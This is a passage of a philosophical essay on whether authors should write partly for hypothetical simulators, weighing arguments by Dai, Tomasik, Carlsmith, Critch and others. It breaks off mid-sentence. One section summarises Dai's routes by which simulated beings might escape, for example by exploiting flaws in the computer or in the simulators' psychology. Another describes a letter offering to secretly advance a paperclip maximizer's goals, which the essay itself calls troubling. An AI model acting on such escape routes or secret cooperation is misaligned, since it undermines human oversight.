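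Tomasik's ratio of ten million is based on a value of D for a project with a reasonable chance of shaping the future. Most essays about distant civilisations have a much smaller chance, so the ratio doesn't mean that she should write hers. If her essay had a D of 10^-12, then with his values for T and F, L/S would be 0.01 and the guide would be a hundred times as valuable as the essay. An author with a real chance of preventing an irreversible disaster could use a much higher D and reach the opposite conclusion.

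The possibility of short simulations also affects when to publish. Say the nurse could release a rough guide today that would help 1,000 people, or spend ten years on a better one that would help 3,000. If only the unsimulated world counted, she should wait. But suppose she also has 99 simulated copies, and 80 of their simulations will end within the ten years. Publishing today helps 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 people, while waiting helps 20 × 3,000 = 60,000, so she should publish today.

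Her guide should be complete in itself, because some of its readers may never see a second volume. It should tell them what to do with the supplies they already have. She should give it first to people who treat burns now, such as parents, cooks and local clinic staff. She doesn't need to address the simulators, since the guide helps these readers whether or not anyone is watching, and Tomasik doubts that simulated people could do much good by informing their simulators.

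## Writing for simulators as an additional audience

In 2010 Dai allowed that an author might act mostly as if the unsimulated copy were the only one. He has since moved away from that position, although he thinks it has become conventional wisdom on LessWrong. In a comment from about 2025, he says that over "the subsequent 15 years" he came to give more weight to influencing the multiverse (all universes) through his simulated copies. He now considers this about as important as influencing unsimulated universes.

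In practice, this mostly means he treats possible simulators as an additional audience for his thinking and writing. He hopes some of them will find his ideas useful or interesting, even if most people in this world ignore them.

Dai is comparing how much he can achieve by each route, not claiming a 50% chance of being simulated. Someone with a million simulated copies could still find the two routes equal if each copy achieved very little. Suppose an author scores two drafts out of ten for each audience. One draft scores 10 for readers in the unsimulated world and 1 for simulators, and the other scores 8 and 7. The author whom Dai described in 2010 would publish the first draft. An author who gives both audiences equal weight would publish the second, because its scores total 15 rather than 11.

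Hardly anyone has defended this choice of audience in print. Dai's defence is a short forum comment that lists four reasons without developing them. Around 2014, a forum reader suggested to Tomasik that simulators might notice a really good idea inside a simulation and use it outside, but this too was only a remark in a discussion. Hanson and Tallinn wrote about influencing simulators through how one lives, and said little about what to write.

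### Dai's four reasons

Dai gives these reasons for the change:

1. There are probably universes with far greater computing resources than ours, so there are more simulations containing him than he had thought.
2. Simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, which was the main motive people discussed in 2010. He mentions acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, research into which superintelligences exist across the multiverse, gathering philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism.
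3. He has been fortunate in various ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation.
4. Our civilisation is doing badly, which makes it less valuable to try to influence the unsimulated world. He thinks it more likely than in 2010 that we will go through the transition to advanced AI blindly, while the main decision makers ignore important philosophical and strategic ideas.

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate. Each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same.

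The first reason comes from *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a post from June 2018. Bostrom had considered simulators who live in a universe like ours at a later date. Dai added simulators in much larger or richer universes, which he thought likely to exist under an assumption such as the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure is a universe. He listed several ways simulated people might escape into such a universe. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology, or the simulators might release them out of altruism or because they wanted someone to talk to. At least some of these routes could begin with something the simulators read.

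In 2018, however, he left the task to a superintelligence descended from us. It would first have to work out whether trying to influence richer universes was a good idea, and he worried that a mistake anywhere in the reasoning could waste an enormous amount of value. He advised improving our civilisation's ability to do philosophy. A later reviewer of the post thought nobody with a present-day human brain should act mainly to affect other universes. Writing for simulators as an additional audience is probably compatible with that warning, as long as the essay would be worth publishing without them.

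The second reason changes who the simulators are. Our successors may already have the author's essay in an archive, while strangers studying alien civilisations may never have seen anything like it. It is easier to imagine a simulated author telling these strangers something new, but the author also knows even less about them.

Dai's third reason is awkwardly worded for someone who rejects probabilities of being in a simulation. He may mean that fortunate lives are more common in simulations, so more of the copies who share his good fortune are simulated. The fourth reason lowers the value of the alternative, whereas the others give simulated copies more influence. Dai has compared AI companies that employ almost no professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Someone who thinks the people in charge won't listen has less to lose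 by writing partly for somebody else.

Another forum member asked what had convinced Dai that richer universes exist, and said he found it hard even to think about which ones to admit. His intuition was that if some universes can compute things that no ordinary computer can, then one of them almost surely runs every possible program, including one that produces us. But he thought this raised many difficulties for reasoning about our place in the multiverse. Dai replied that he had a similar intuition, that all of this seemed very difficult to reason about, and that he had only given his best guess.

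### From one decision to two audiences

Dai doesn't explain how to get from deciding for all of one's copies to writing for simulators. The argument seems to need these steps, four of which go beyond anything in his 2010 comment or his four reasons:

1. Whatever the author writes, all of his copies write.
2. Enough of those copies are in simulations for their effects to matter.
3. *Added:* Some simulators read what the copies write, or learn of it in another way.
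4. *Added:* What they learn could benefit them.
5. *Added:* The author cares about that benefit.
6. *Added:* The same text can serve simulators and ordinary readers.
7. The author should therefore write with both audiences in mind.

Bostrom's simulators can read everything, but they won't necessarily pay attention to it. Someone who runs a billion histories to find out how often civilisations survive might record one number from each and delete the rest. A simulator collecting philosophical ideas would look at the essays, or have a program search them. So the author needs some simulators to have a motive for reading the essays, and Dai's list of motives gives a reason to expect that a few will.

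Whether simulators could learn anything from us is a large question. Dai hopes only to "benefit or interest" them, and an essay can interest a reader who already knows its conclusion. But then its value is more like that of a good story than a discovery.

The premise about caring is easy to overlook. An author who wants to help strangers in distant countries or future centuries may see no reason to exclude strangers who run simulations, but he might not want to help all of them, since an idea that makes a cruel simulator more effective could do harm. An author who wants only a reward for himself doesn't need this premise, but then he is following Hanson's advice.

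Whether the last of the added premises holds depends on the subject. An argument about how to compare theories of value might be useful to anyone who can reason, while a bus timetable is useful only where the buses run. Since the copies all write the same page, the author can't write one thing for ordinary readers and another for simulators. He can choose a subject that both could use, and he can state his assumptions and explain terms an outsider wouldn't know, as he would need to for a reader a thousand years from now.

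To see how the premises combine, suppose an author is considering an extra chapter. Let m be the number of separate groups of simulators with a copy of him in their simulations, r the chance that a given group reads the chapter, p the chance that it contains an idea the group lacks, and v the value of that idea to the group. Let k be how much he cares about their benefit compared with that of ordinary readers, and c the total cost of the chapter to ordinary readers in all the worlds. He should add the chapter if

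m × r × p × v × k > c.

Say the longer book costs readers in the unsimulated world 5 units and readers in each of 1,000 short simulations 0.01 units, which makes c equal to 15. If a different group runs each simulation, with r = 10%, p = 1%, v = 200 and k = ½, the left side is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 200 × ½ = 100,

and he should include the chapter. If the chance of a new idea is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the benefit falls to 10 and he should leave it out.

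The result also changes if one group runs all 1,000 simulations. That group will almost certainly come across the chapter in at least one of them, so r is close to 1, but it gains nothing from learning the same idea again. The benefit is then about 0.01 × 200 × ½ = 1, far below the cost. This limit doesn't apply to a nurse with 1,000 copies, because each copy helps a different set of patients. For an author who writes for simulators, the number of different simulators matters more than the number of copies, but is harder to guess.

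### A letter asking for mercy

An author can also ask simulators for something. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) is addressed to a simulator that is a paperclip maximizer, a standard example in discussions of AI risk of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Miller and Turchin find it suspiciously convenient to be alive just as a biological species is about to build superintelligence. They suspect that a paperclip maximizer is simulating such moments to learn what kinds of superintelligence it will meet as it spreads through the universe.

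They ask it to keep the simulation running and to improve human intelligence and knowledge as far as it considers safe. Since they don't expect to change its goal, they argue only that humans would be useful to it. Humans might notice its blind spots, just as outside researchers made AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board. They could also search its plans for weaknesses and give it practice in negotiating with aliens. If the simulator is itself simulated, kindness to humans might impress whoever is watching it. Continuing the simulation would take few resources compared with what it has already used.

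They also propose an acausal trade. Humans in some unsimulated branch of the universe may avoid building a paperclip maximizer. If those humans predict that this one will treat its simulated humans well, they could make some paperclips in return.

More troublingly, they offer to start advancing the simulator's objectives before it reveals itself to everyone else. If it wants this, they invite it to send them a discreet but unmistakable signal, such as a large improvement in their own wealth, health or intelligence. If it decides to end the simulation anyway, they ask it to minimise suffering. They also ask for some time before the end in which it would explain its goals and make them intelligent enough to write a better appeal.

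Dai hopes that the simulators will benefit from his ideas, whereas for Miller and Turchin, benefiting the simulator is a way to get what they want, so they don't need to care about paperclips. But they need the simulator to respond, which is a lot to ask, while Dai's ideas could help a simulator who never responds.

The request is also useful only to simulated copies. An unsimulated author who sends it spends time and perhaps loses some readers, but gets nothing back. The letter depends on a detailed guess about its recipient. A simulator who was a historian or wanted entertainment would have little use for most of what it offers.

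One reader commented under the letter that he had never written one like it. He had always assumed that a superintelligence that knew it had to run simulations to learn about aliens would work out the letter's contents for itself, and he asked whether it could fail to do so. One of the two authors replied that the simulator might be running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring nearly all the details, so writing might slightly raise the chance of being noticed. He also said that showing some initiative might make the letter writers more attractive partners, and that discussing acausal trade could affect which bargain the parties settle on.

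The reader then raised a better objection. A simulator that runs a history to learn about the real world can't intervene in a way that spoils the result. It could grant favours only where they would not affect history and where no scientist or journalist would record them. He asked whether the petitioners were willing to live in those "dark corners", or to give up their blessings whenever they left. An intelligence upgrade for all of humanity could not be confined to such a corner. A simulator that had already learned what it wanted might be freer to respond, which makes the request for a last interval more plausible than the request to upgrade everyone now.

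### Conduct for unseen judges

A person might instead try to behave in ways simulators would approve of, without sending them any message. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) gives one account of what very different observers might agree on.

Critch begins with a problem in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling. You and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but you haven't set a time or place, and the phone network and internet are down across the city. You both know this, and each of you knows the other knows. Critch guesses that you would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because you would expect your friend to look for the most guessable answer too. If ten strangers join the game, you should become more confident in the Eiffel Tower, because a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's choice.

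Critch applies this to moral questions. He imagines asking every member of a population separately whether something is good or bad, when they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. If that answer is "good", the thing is Schelling-good for that population. In the "cosmic" version, the population includes all plausible intelligent civilisations. These civilisations share no history or landmarks, so they can rely only on very general facts, such as what helps civilisations survive and grow. He thinks questions like "is lying bad?" may still have a natural answer. Here "bad" means only that lying counts against a plan, not that nobody should ever lie.

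He distinguishes "Schelling-good" from "good". Calling something Schelling-good is a prediction about what others would say in a certain kind of game. He also notes that many cultures have encouraged moral agreement by appealing to unseen beings who might judge our behaviour. He thinks part of this effect may come from reasoning about what such observers would think, and that we can reason this way without fear or worship, and without being confident that any particular civilisation exists.

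Most of the post isn't about simulators, but he makes the connection in the discussion under it. He argues that humans and AI systems are both less likely to have their simulation shut down if they pay some attention to moral principles that hold at every scale, from small groups to whole civilisations. He presents this as one consideration among many, not an overriding one. He also thinks outsiders could learn how we behave by proving things about us, without running us step by step, and he expects this to have a stronger effect than simulation. Such outsiders might never read what an author writes, but the author could still matter to them by being the sort of person who writes honestly.

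He also distinguishes simulations from what he calls vivaria, computer worlds that don't imitate anything. If he found himself in a simulation, he might go on acting as though he weren't, since that would help the simulators with their purpose. In a vivarium, he might look for other instructions from its creators. He thinks our world is more likely to be a vivarium than a simulation. Another participant disagreed because he thought other civilisations would have stronger reasons to simulate our laws of physics than to build a world like ours from scratch.

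An author who wanted the approval of such judges would try to be accurate, fair and useful. Ordinary readers want the same, so this approach requires the least extra effort of the three. It would also probably rule out Miller and Turchin's offer to work secretly for a paperclip maximizer. But Critch's definition covers what beings would answer if they were trying to agree, and simulators needn't be trying to agree with anyone. A simulator who wants a dramatic story may keep running a liar despite knowing that lying is Schelling-bad.

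### Writing that creates copies

In the cases so far, the copies existed whatever the author wrote, but a text can also help determine which copies exist, because simulators might use it to reconstruct its author. In *Writing For The AIs*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates three aims people have when they write for AI systems: teaching AIs what you know, persuading them of what you believe, and helping them model you in enough detail to recreate or simulate you later.

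He has no practical objection to being recreated, but the idea gives him the creeps. He hates the result when AIs imitate his style, and he doesn't want future beings to play with models of him to see what bloggers were like "back when everyone was stupid". He also doubts that even a superintelligence could recover him from his writing, since many people share similar opinions and style. He is most drawn to a half-formed hope that a model of him might move an AI towards his values. Yet he is uneasy about imposing his tastes on his descendants, and he wonders whether a short list of moral opinions would work as well as a whole writing career.

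His doubt about recovering the author matters here because a copy has to decide as the original does. Dai warned on LessWrong that people who leave too much public writing online may let strangers simulate them later, "for benign or nefarious purposes". A reader asked an AI how Dai would reply and reported that the simulated Dai had deleted the reader's comment. The real Dai left it up, so the imitation was not a copy of him in that decision, even if it sounded like him, though a far better reconstruction might be.

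If such reconstructions are possible, publishing more may increase the number of copies an author has. Like the official with the treaty, the author would then be deciding how many copies there are. Suppose later simulators could create 50 accurate copies of a novelist with her letters and none without them. She has a reason to publish the letters if she expects the copies to have good lives, and a reason to burn the letters if she expects the simulators to mistreat the copies.

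Writing to be copied may also conflict with writing to inform simulators. If the simulators reconstructed the novelist from her letters, they had already read them. When her copies write the letters again, the simulators can learn nothing new from the words, though they might learn something from the drafts she threw away.

Alexander sees a related difficulty in persuading an AI. If the AI averages over everything people have written, one essay will hardly count among millions of forum comments and thousands of journal articles. If it thinks the question through for itself, it may soon get far beyond the essay. A writer can influence the AI only if it falls somewhere between these extremes, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would put it there.

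## How much the simulated copies should count

Alexander's doubt that even a superintelligence could recover him from his writing applies to most authors. If nobody can reconstruct a person accurately, even billions of ancestor simulations may contain no copy of that person. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith raised a more general version of this problem in an essay that he later rewrote as a chapter of his Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022).

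### Would any simulation contain this author?

In the essay, Carlsmith imagines drawing a map of the world as we ordinarily think it is. You start with what you can see, such as the books on your shelf, and then add your city, your planet and its future. In that future, a civilisation runs a huge number of ancestor simulations. It makes them as accurate as it can, but no record of your bookshelf has survived, so nobody in the simulations sees those books. When you look for yourself on the finished map, only one person sees what you see, and that person is outside the simulations.

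The point is easier to accept when the difference is larger. If a world government allowed only simulations of squid-people, you could look at your arms and conclude that you weren't simulated. By this reasoning, the books provide the same kind of evidence as your arms.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the bookshelf is a bad argument for being unsimulated. His example is a scientist in a room with a scanner and a button. If she presses the button, the scanner creates nine simulated people with exactly her experiences, so anyone about to press it should suspect that she is one of the nine. If the scanner can't reproduce the random specks of light in her visual field, she could point to a speck and declare herself the original. But her simulated counterparts could reason the same way about their own specks, and all nine would be wrong. It would also be strange for her to lose her confidence because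 a student left a note saying he had fixed the scanner.

He therefore compares whole worlds, using the probabilities you would give them before seeing anything. Suppose each world has one unsimulated history and nine simulated ones, and your bookshelf appears in exactly one of the ten. It is equally likely to be in any of them, so when you see it, your probability of being unsimulated is 10%.

This again gives you reason to worry that you are simulated, but you have no copies in the same world, because only one person in each world sees your books. If you counted only people with exactly your observations, you would have no unsimulated counterpart in nine of the ten worlds, so you could no longer assume, as Tallinn does, that some version of you is acting in the physical universe. You could still choose a policy for all ten worlds, as an updateless person would.

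### How alike two authors have to be

Dai's rule applies to people who decide alike, whether or not they see the same things. Tomasik expects simulations by different civilisations to differ in many small details, down to single neurons. He thinks a brain is probably robust enough that several slightly different versions would make the same decisions, and so would all be copies.

Someone with a different book on his shelf therefore still counts as the author's copy when the author is choosing an audience. But if the essay grew out of an argument in a book that this person doesn't have, he may write about something else.

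Near-copies are much less likely to match on a whole text than on one decision. Suppose that at each word, a near-copy who has agreed with the original so far has a 99.9% chance of choosing the same next word. The chance that they produce the same 2,000-word essay is 0.999^2000, or about 14%, and for an 80,000-word book it is practically zero. But if the decision to write for simulators is also 99.9% reliable, nearly all the near-copies will make it. Their texts can share a subject, an argument and an audience, and small differences in wording won't matter to their readers.

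*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives some reason to expect a simulated copy's choices to closely match the original's. It considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates your thoughts. If the simulation is so good that you can't tell whether you are the simulated or the real participant, it is hard to imagine that it predicts your choice with only 70% accuracy, so the paper treats accuracy close to 100% as typical.

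That is plausible for a predictor who has modelled one particular person. It is less plausible for ancestor simulations, because the simulators may have invented people to fill gaps in their records. Those people can't tell that they are simulated either, and they needn't resemble anybody. Tomasik's assumption that a full simulation of Earth in 2016 would include him is therefore optimistic. If only one simulation in 1,000 contains someone who would decide as a given author does, a million simulations contain 1,000 copies of that author.

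### Richer universes

Dai offers four reasons for giving simulated copies more weight. The one that could increase the number of simulated copies most is the existence of universes with far more computing power than ours. It is enough for some large universe to run a faithful simulation of ours, as a reader explained in a discussion of an excerpt from Dai's post, so the argument doesn't require that we are probably simulated.

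However, more copies need not mean a larger audience. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* includes "natural simulations", in which a very large universe happens to contain a simulation of ours that no one intended. An author's copies there have no simulators to write for. Dai also describes how we might have influence without having copies. Some universes might contain halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and their answers to some questions might depend on what we decide.

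Even if these universes exist, an author has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose we rank universes by size, and each rank contains ten times as many copies as the one before. If each rank gets a twentieth of the weight of the previous one, the contributions (copies multiplied by weight) are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they add up to 2. If each rank gets a fifth instead, the contributions double at every step, so the total grows without limit and the largest universes dominate. Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall.

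Dai wrote that no empirical feedback on such questions seems possible. He listed several likely mistakes, including miscalculating the expected value of trying to influence other universes and not knowing how to value the strange beings in them. He also wasn't sure whether the idea was a form of Pascal's mugging. He later called his view a best guess, which seems like the right level of confidence. This means the reason with the largest possible effect also has the least support.

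Believing in richer universes might not change what one should do now, either. A commenter on the post considered someone undecided between a theory that gives overwhelming weight to infinite universes and one that gives weight to all universes. He thought this person should probably still protect our universe's resources, because our successors could use them to trade or to look for ways of influencing other universes.

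### More reasons to simulate

Dai's longer list of motives makes it more likely that someone would simulate us, but simulation may be a poor way to pursue some of them. Critch argues in another post that it is a poor way to pursue acausal trade. In the usual story, two civilisations simulate each other, so each simulation contains another simulation, without end. He thinks they could reach agreement with far fewer resources by writing arguments about each other.

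His example is Payor's Lemma, a result in logic. Let x be "both civilisations cooperate", and write □x for "it is provable that x". Suppose both are disposed to cooperate if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, or □(□x → x) → x. Six lines then show that they cooperate:

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whatever anyone can prove.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 is provable, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x.
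3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither civilisation has to run the other. Critch also thinks bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation should instead ask what norms a great many civilisations could agree on.

If Critch is right, there will be fewer simulations for trade. But a civilisation can write a proof about another only if it knows something about how the other reasons. One commenter objected that without simulations, civilisations could cooperate only with those they can prove will reciprocate. Civilisations may also need simulations to find out who else exists, which is close to two other motives Dai gives for running them, curiosity about aliens and research into superintelligences. Critch's argument doesn't affect simulations run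 for entertainment, altruism or gathering philosophical ideas.

These other simulators might not run many copies of any particular author. Aliens who have never heard of Earth could simulate him only by running a history that happened to produce him, and a simulator who wants entertainment may prefer invented people. Dai's second reason is therefore better evidence that some simulators would be interested in an essay than that its author has many copies.

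### Good fortune

Dai thinks he has been lucky in ways that are more likely if he is in a simulation. Carlsmith doubts that being unusual is further evidence of being simulated, and compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that simulations exist. If they do, there are 100 simulations of the whole of our history, each containing both men, and a million more that contain only Trump. If both men take the 40% as given, the janitor's probability of being simulated is 0.4 × 100/101, or 39.6%, and Trump's is almost exactly 40%. Trump has about ten thousand times as many simulated copies, but his probability is less than half a percentage point higher, because the janitor was already almost certain to be simulated if simulations exist.

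This is a good objection to using fame or luck to raise one's probability of being simulated. It is weaker against Dai, who adds up effects across copies. The janitor has an expected 40 simulated copies and Trump has about 400,000, so Trump has far more reason to consider what simulators might learn from him. If simulators favour fortunate people, a fortunate author should give his simulated copies more weight, even if his probability of being simulated hardly changes.

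But nobody knows whether they do, and Dai doesn't say what his good fortune consists of. Most people can find some way in which they have been unusually lucky. If there are 50 independent kinds of luck, and each comes to one person in 20, about 92% of people will have at least one. Carlsmith suspects that this sort of argument feels more convincing than it should. It should count for very little unless someone can name a specific kind of luck and a reason for simulators to select for it.

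### A poor outlook

Dai's pessimism about our civilisation affects only what the unsimulated copy can achieve. Suppose an author's influence on the unsimulated world was worth 8 units in 2010 and his influence through simulations was worth 2. If the first figure falls to 2, the two become equally important. He should then spend a larger share of his effort on simulators, but he can achieve less in total than before.

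The fall itself is uncertain. If decision makers are ignoring important ideas, an essay is less likely to reach them but may do more good if it does. A tenfold rise in the value of being heard would offset a tenfold drop in the chance of being heard. A civilisation that handles advanced AI badly might also never run ancestor simulations, which would leave its authors with fewer simulated copies. This matters less to Dai, because many of the simulators he has in mind aren't our descendants.

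### Copies that are hard to find

Even an author who knew how many copies he had might not count them all equally. Some people propose giving a being less weight if it takes a longer description to locate it among everything that exists. They measure the description's length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. In the usual version, each extra binary digit in the program halves the weight.

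Tomasik illustrates the idea with a person who is the 10,481,284,089th human born since AD 0. If he is unsimulated, it may be enough to add that he lived on the planet that started the later civilisation. To locate a simulated version, one might also have to specify planet 5,381,320,108, compartment 82,201 and simulation 861. Tomasik intends these only as rough illustrations. Writing the three extra numbers takes about 58 binary digits, a penalty that would leave the simulated person with about 1/(4 × 10^17) of the unsimulated person's weight.

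If there were a copy at every address of this kind, the roughly 4 × 10^17 copies would together weigh about as much as the unsimulated person. In general, picking out one of n copies takes about log₂ n bits, so each copy has a weight of about 1/n and all of them together have a weight of about one. Making more copies then adds almost nothing to the total weight, and the result is similar to averaging over copies instead of adding them up.

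Tomasik replies that the penalty would also apply to the other minds of the far future, many of which would be just as hard to locate. It would therefore reduce the importance of the long run as well, and only a detailed calculation could show whether the short run or the long run loses more. This is a fair reply for his comparison of the two, but it doesn't help someone comparing simulated people with unsimulated people alive today, since only the simulated ones need the longer address.

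The penalty reduces the value of helping people who are hard to locate. It may matter less to someone who writes for simulators, because simulators could be easier to locate than anyone inside their computers. Simulators in a distant and complicated universe might still get very little weight, because describing them would require describing that universe first.

Tomasik allows for a different discount on copies in crude simulations. If everyone in such a simulation has a third of the usual sentience, a copy there can do only about a third as much good for its neighbours, so it counts as a third of a copy. An author who writes for simulators has no reason to apply this discount, because the simulators get the same essay even if the simulation that produces it is crude.

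### Whether duplicates add anything

Dai himself has doubted that more copies of a person are worth much more than one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, he imagines learning that our whole world is one of 100 identical simulations, which will stay identical until the end of the universe. The organisation running them is nearly out of money, and can either keep one and shut down the other 99, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way, so someone who values each copy equally would be indifferent. Dai would prefer to keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would agree.

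If v(n) is the value of having n copies, Dai's preference means that v(1) > 0.01 × v(100), so 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much as one. For example, if value grew with the square root of the number of copies, 100 copies would be worth ten times as much as one, and the gamble would be worth a tenth as much as the safe choice. Dai had no theory to support the preference and said some of his own ideas seemed to conflict with it.

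His readers disagreed about it. One thought it could be ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risking money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so one would still have to explain why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth. Another reader asked what would happen if someone else were certain to keep 50 more copies running. Indifference then seems more reasonable, which suggests that people mainly fear losing the last copy. One reader preferred the gamble because the safe choice makes 99 deaths certain.

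Tomasik finds it intuitively wrong to treat many copies of a brain as hardly more important than one. He supports this with an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do. If duplicates added nothing, nobody could make the world better or worse by causing pain or pleasure, and we should reject that conclusion. The argument is strong against giving duplicates no value at all, but weaker against Dai's preference, which a participant in the discussion suggested might apply only to copies that are close together.

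Tomasik also points out that what counts as a duplicate is partly a matter of opinion. A program running on two laptops has the same logic on both, but it runs on different matter in different surroundings. And since most simulations would probably differ in small details, the people in them might not be exact duplicates. They can be similar enough to make the same decisions but different enough to count separately. He admits that someone who also gives little value to near-duplicates may not find his argument for short-term helping very convincing.

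Under the square-root rule, a nurse whose guide helps the same patients in 10,000 nearly identical simulations would do only 100 times as much good as in one. The rule gives no reason to discount the benefits when an author writes for 10,000 different groups of simulators, because those groups aren't duplicates.

### What evidence could change the weights

Evidence could settle some of these questions. Someone could reconstruct a living person from their letters and records, give both the same hundred decisions to make, and count how often they agree. This would show whether ancestor simulations based on such records are likely to contain copies in the sense that matters here.

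Counting the copies' decisions wouldn't show which copy a person should expect to be. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a case in which scientists scan you in your sleep and simulate many slightly altered versions of you. Physics describes one person beforehand and many people afterwards, and according to the paper's case for idealism, no test that other people could check would show how you should divide your expectations among them. An author who follows Dai's rule doesn't need to divide his expectations, but he still has to decide how much each altered version matters, and the count won't settle that either.

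Physical signs of a simulation would be more dramatic. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, mentions limits from a finite computational grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and computing shortcuts that we might observe as quantum phenomena. Failing to find any would be only weak evidence that we aren't simulated, because competent simulators could probably hide them.

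An unmistakable sign of being in a simulation would change what an author can do more than how much he should count each copy. Only simulated copies would ever see such a sign, so those who did could write differently from the unsimulated author. The best policy might be to address the simulators after seeing a sign and otherwise to write mainly for ordinary readers. Authors who have seen nothing unusual would still have to choose one text for everyone in the same position, simulated or not.

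For some versions of the simulation argument, even evidence about computing power may hardly matter. In his thesis, Carlsmith prefers versions that don't rely on such empirical assumptions, though he also explores their complications. His earlier essay describes one. Suppose all our evidence is against simulations: they seem to need far too much computing power, every government has banned them, and an asteroid is about to destroy us. An advanced civilisation might still be running a billion simulations in which people see exactly this evidence. If we thought such a civilisation a million times less likely than the ordinary story, but gave each of its simulations as much weight as one unsimulated history, we would still favour being in a simulation by 1,000 to 1.

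Carlsmith treats this as a reason for caution, and notes that one can give a much lower starting probability to worlds with so many more observers. An author who adds up effects across copies has the same problem, since a one-in-a-million chance of a billion copies counts as much as 1,000 certain copies. The author can avoid it only by setting a much lower starting probability or by giving each extra copy less weight, and would have no observations to guide the choice of either figure.

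## Whether simulators could gain from what a simulated author writes

An author with a billion simulated copies still has no reason to write for simulators if the simulators would gain nothing from it. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik considers the objection that a copy in a short simulation could still affect the distant future by teaching its simulators something. He finds the objection weak because simulators could use better thinkers than us, they can watch us develop no matter what we decide to do, they would learn little from one simulation among many, and we may not want to help them.

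Tomasik was thinking mainly of simulators who want scientific discoveries. Dai's list of motives also includes gathering philosophical ideas, and some of Tomasik's reasons apply less strongly to simulators with that motive.

### Why simulators would consult us

Tomasik thinks simulators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to build artificial general intelligences than to fill fake worlds with primates, only a fraction of whom do research. This seems right for physics, because a simulated physicist studies laws that her simulators chose, so they are unlikely to learn much from her about the laws of their own universe.

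Philosophy could be different, because a civilisation might be good at building computers and bad at philosophy. One forum participant suggested that such a civilisation could simulate others that seemed more competent and take their work. Someone replied that it would be safer to build a philosopher directly, using whatever criteria the simulators would have used to select a civilisation. This reply is strong if the simulators can state their criteria. But they may be unable to do so and still recognise a good argument when they read one, much as people can follow a proof they would never have found.

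Simulators might also want thinkers who are different from them, whether or not they are better. Another suggestion from the forum is that an advanced civilisation might fear that its approach to philosophy is wrong but very attractive once discovered, or that it creates a blind spot hiding the correct approach. Analytic and continental philosophers already have trouble appreciating each other's work. The civilisation might therefore let other traditions develop separately and then compare the results. An AI it had built could easily share its blind spots, whereas simulated primates might not.

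This is probably the best answer to Tomasik that Dai's view allows, but it applies only to simulators who doubt their own methods and can still tell when an outsider has found something. Such simulators could also create a world of full-time philosophers, unlike ours.

In a discussion of how AI might help people with philosophy, someone described Dai's plan as having an AI simulate thousands of civilisations and search them for reasoning that might appeal to him. Dai replied that he would start by putting all the philosophical results in a secure database and running relatively simple algorithms over it to find patterns. This caution makes sense, since people who publish philosophy usually want others to adopt it, and a persuasive text may be wrong. But nobody reads the essays in the first stage of this plan, so a simulated author would contribute to the patterns the algorithms find but would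 have little hope of changing the simulators' minds on their own.

### What simulators learn without our help

If simulators want to see how civilisations develop, an author helps them just by existing. Tomasik doesn't object to this, but he isn't sure it favours any particular action. Whatever the author writes is accurate data about what such authors write, so it is equally useful to the simulators.

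Simulators may not need the author to write anything. If they can read simulated minds, as Bostrom supposes, they could learn her opinions years before she published them.

However, simulators can't find an idea in an author's brain until she has had it. People who write out an argument discover gaps in it, and a finished essay usually contains thoughts that the author didn't have when she began. If she spends a year on one problem instead of another, simulators will have different ideas to find. Dai says that he thinks as well as writes with simulators in mind, and the thinking may matter more than the text to simulators who can read minds.

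So an author who hopes to help the simulators has a reason to choose one subject over another if they collect ideas, but not if they are historians.

### One answer in a survey

Tomasik compares the information from one simulation to a single response in a survey of 5,000 people. One response can change the percentage who say yes by at most 0.02 points. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice the change.

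Someone who decides for all his copies determines the answer in every simulation that contains one. If he has copies in 500 of the 5,000 simulations, his decision can change the result by as much as 10 percentage points. This influence doesn't make the result more useful to the simulators, because they wanted to know how often people like him do something, and they find out whichever way he decides.

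Collecting ideas is more like a search, which can succeed because of a single text. The value of the author's essay then depends on whether the simulators would have found the same idea elsewhere. Suppose they have already read 5,000 other texts, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of containing it. The chance that none of them contained it is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the essay is almost certainly redundant. If each text had only a one in a million chance, there would be about a 99.5% chance that the idea was still new.

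An excellent idea can therefore be nearly worthless to these simulators if many people would have thought of it. Most essays consist largely of such ideas, many of which are very useful to ordinary readers.

### The same essay a thousand times

An author's copies are certain to repeat one another, so if a single group of simulators reads 1,000 of their essays, those essays are worth about as much as one. They may be worth 1,000 times as much if a separate group reads each essay.

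Most cases would be somewhere in between, because simulators may not read everything. Suppose an author has n copies, spread evenly over m groups, and each copy's essay has an independent chance r of being noticed by the group that runs its simulation. The expected number of groups that learn the idea is

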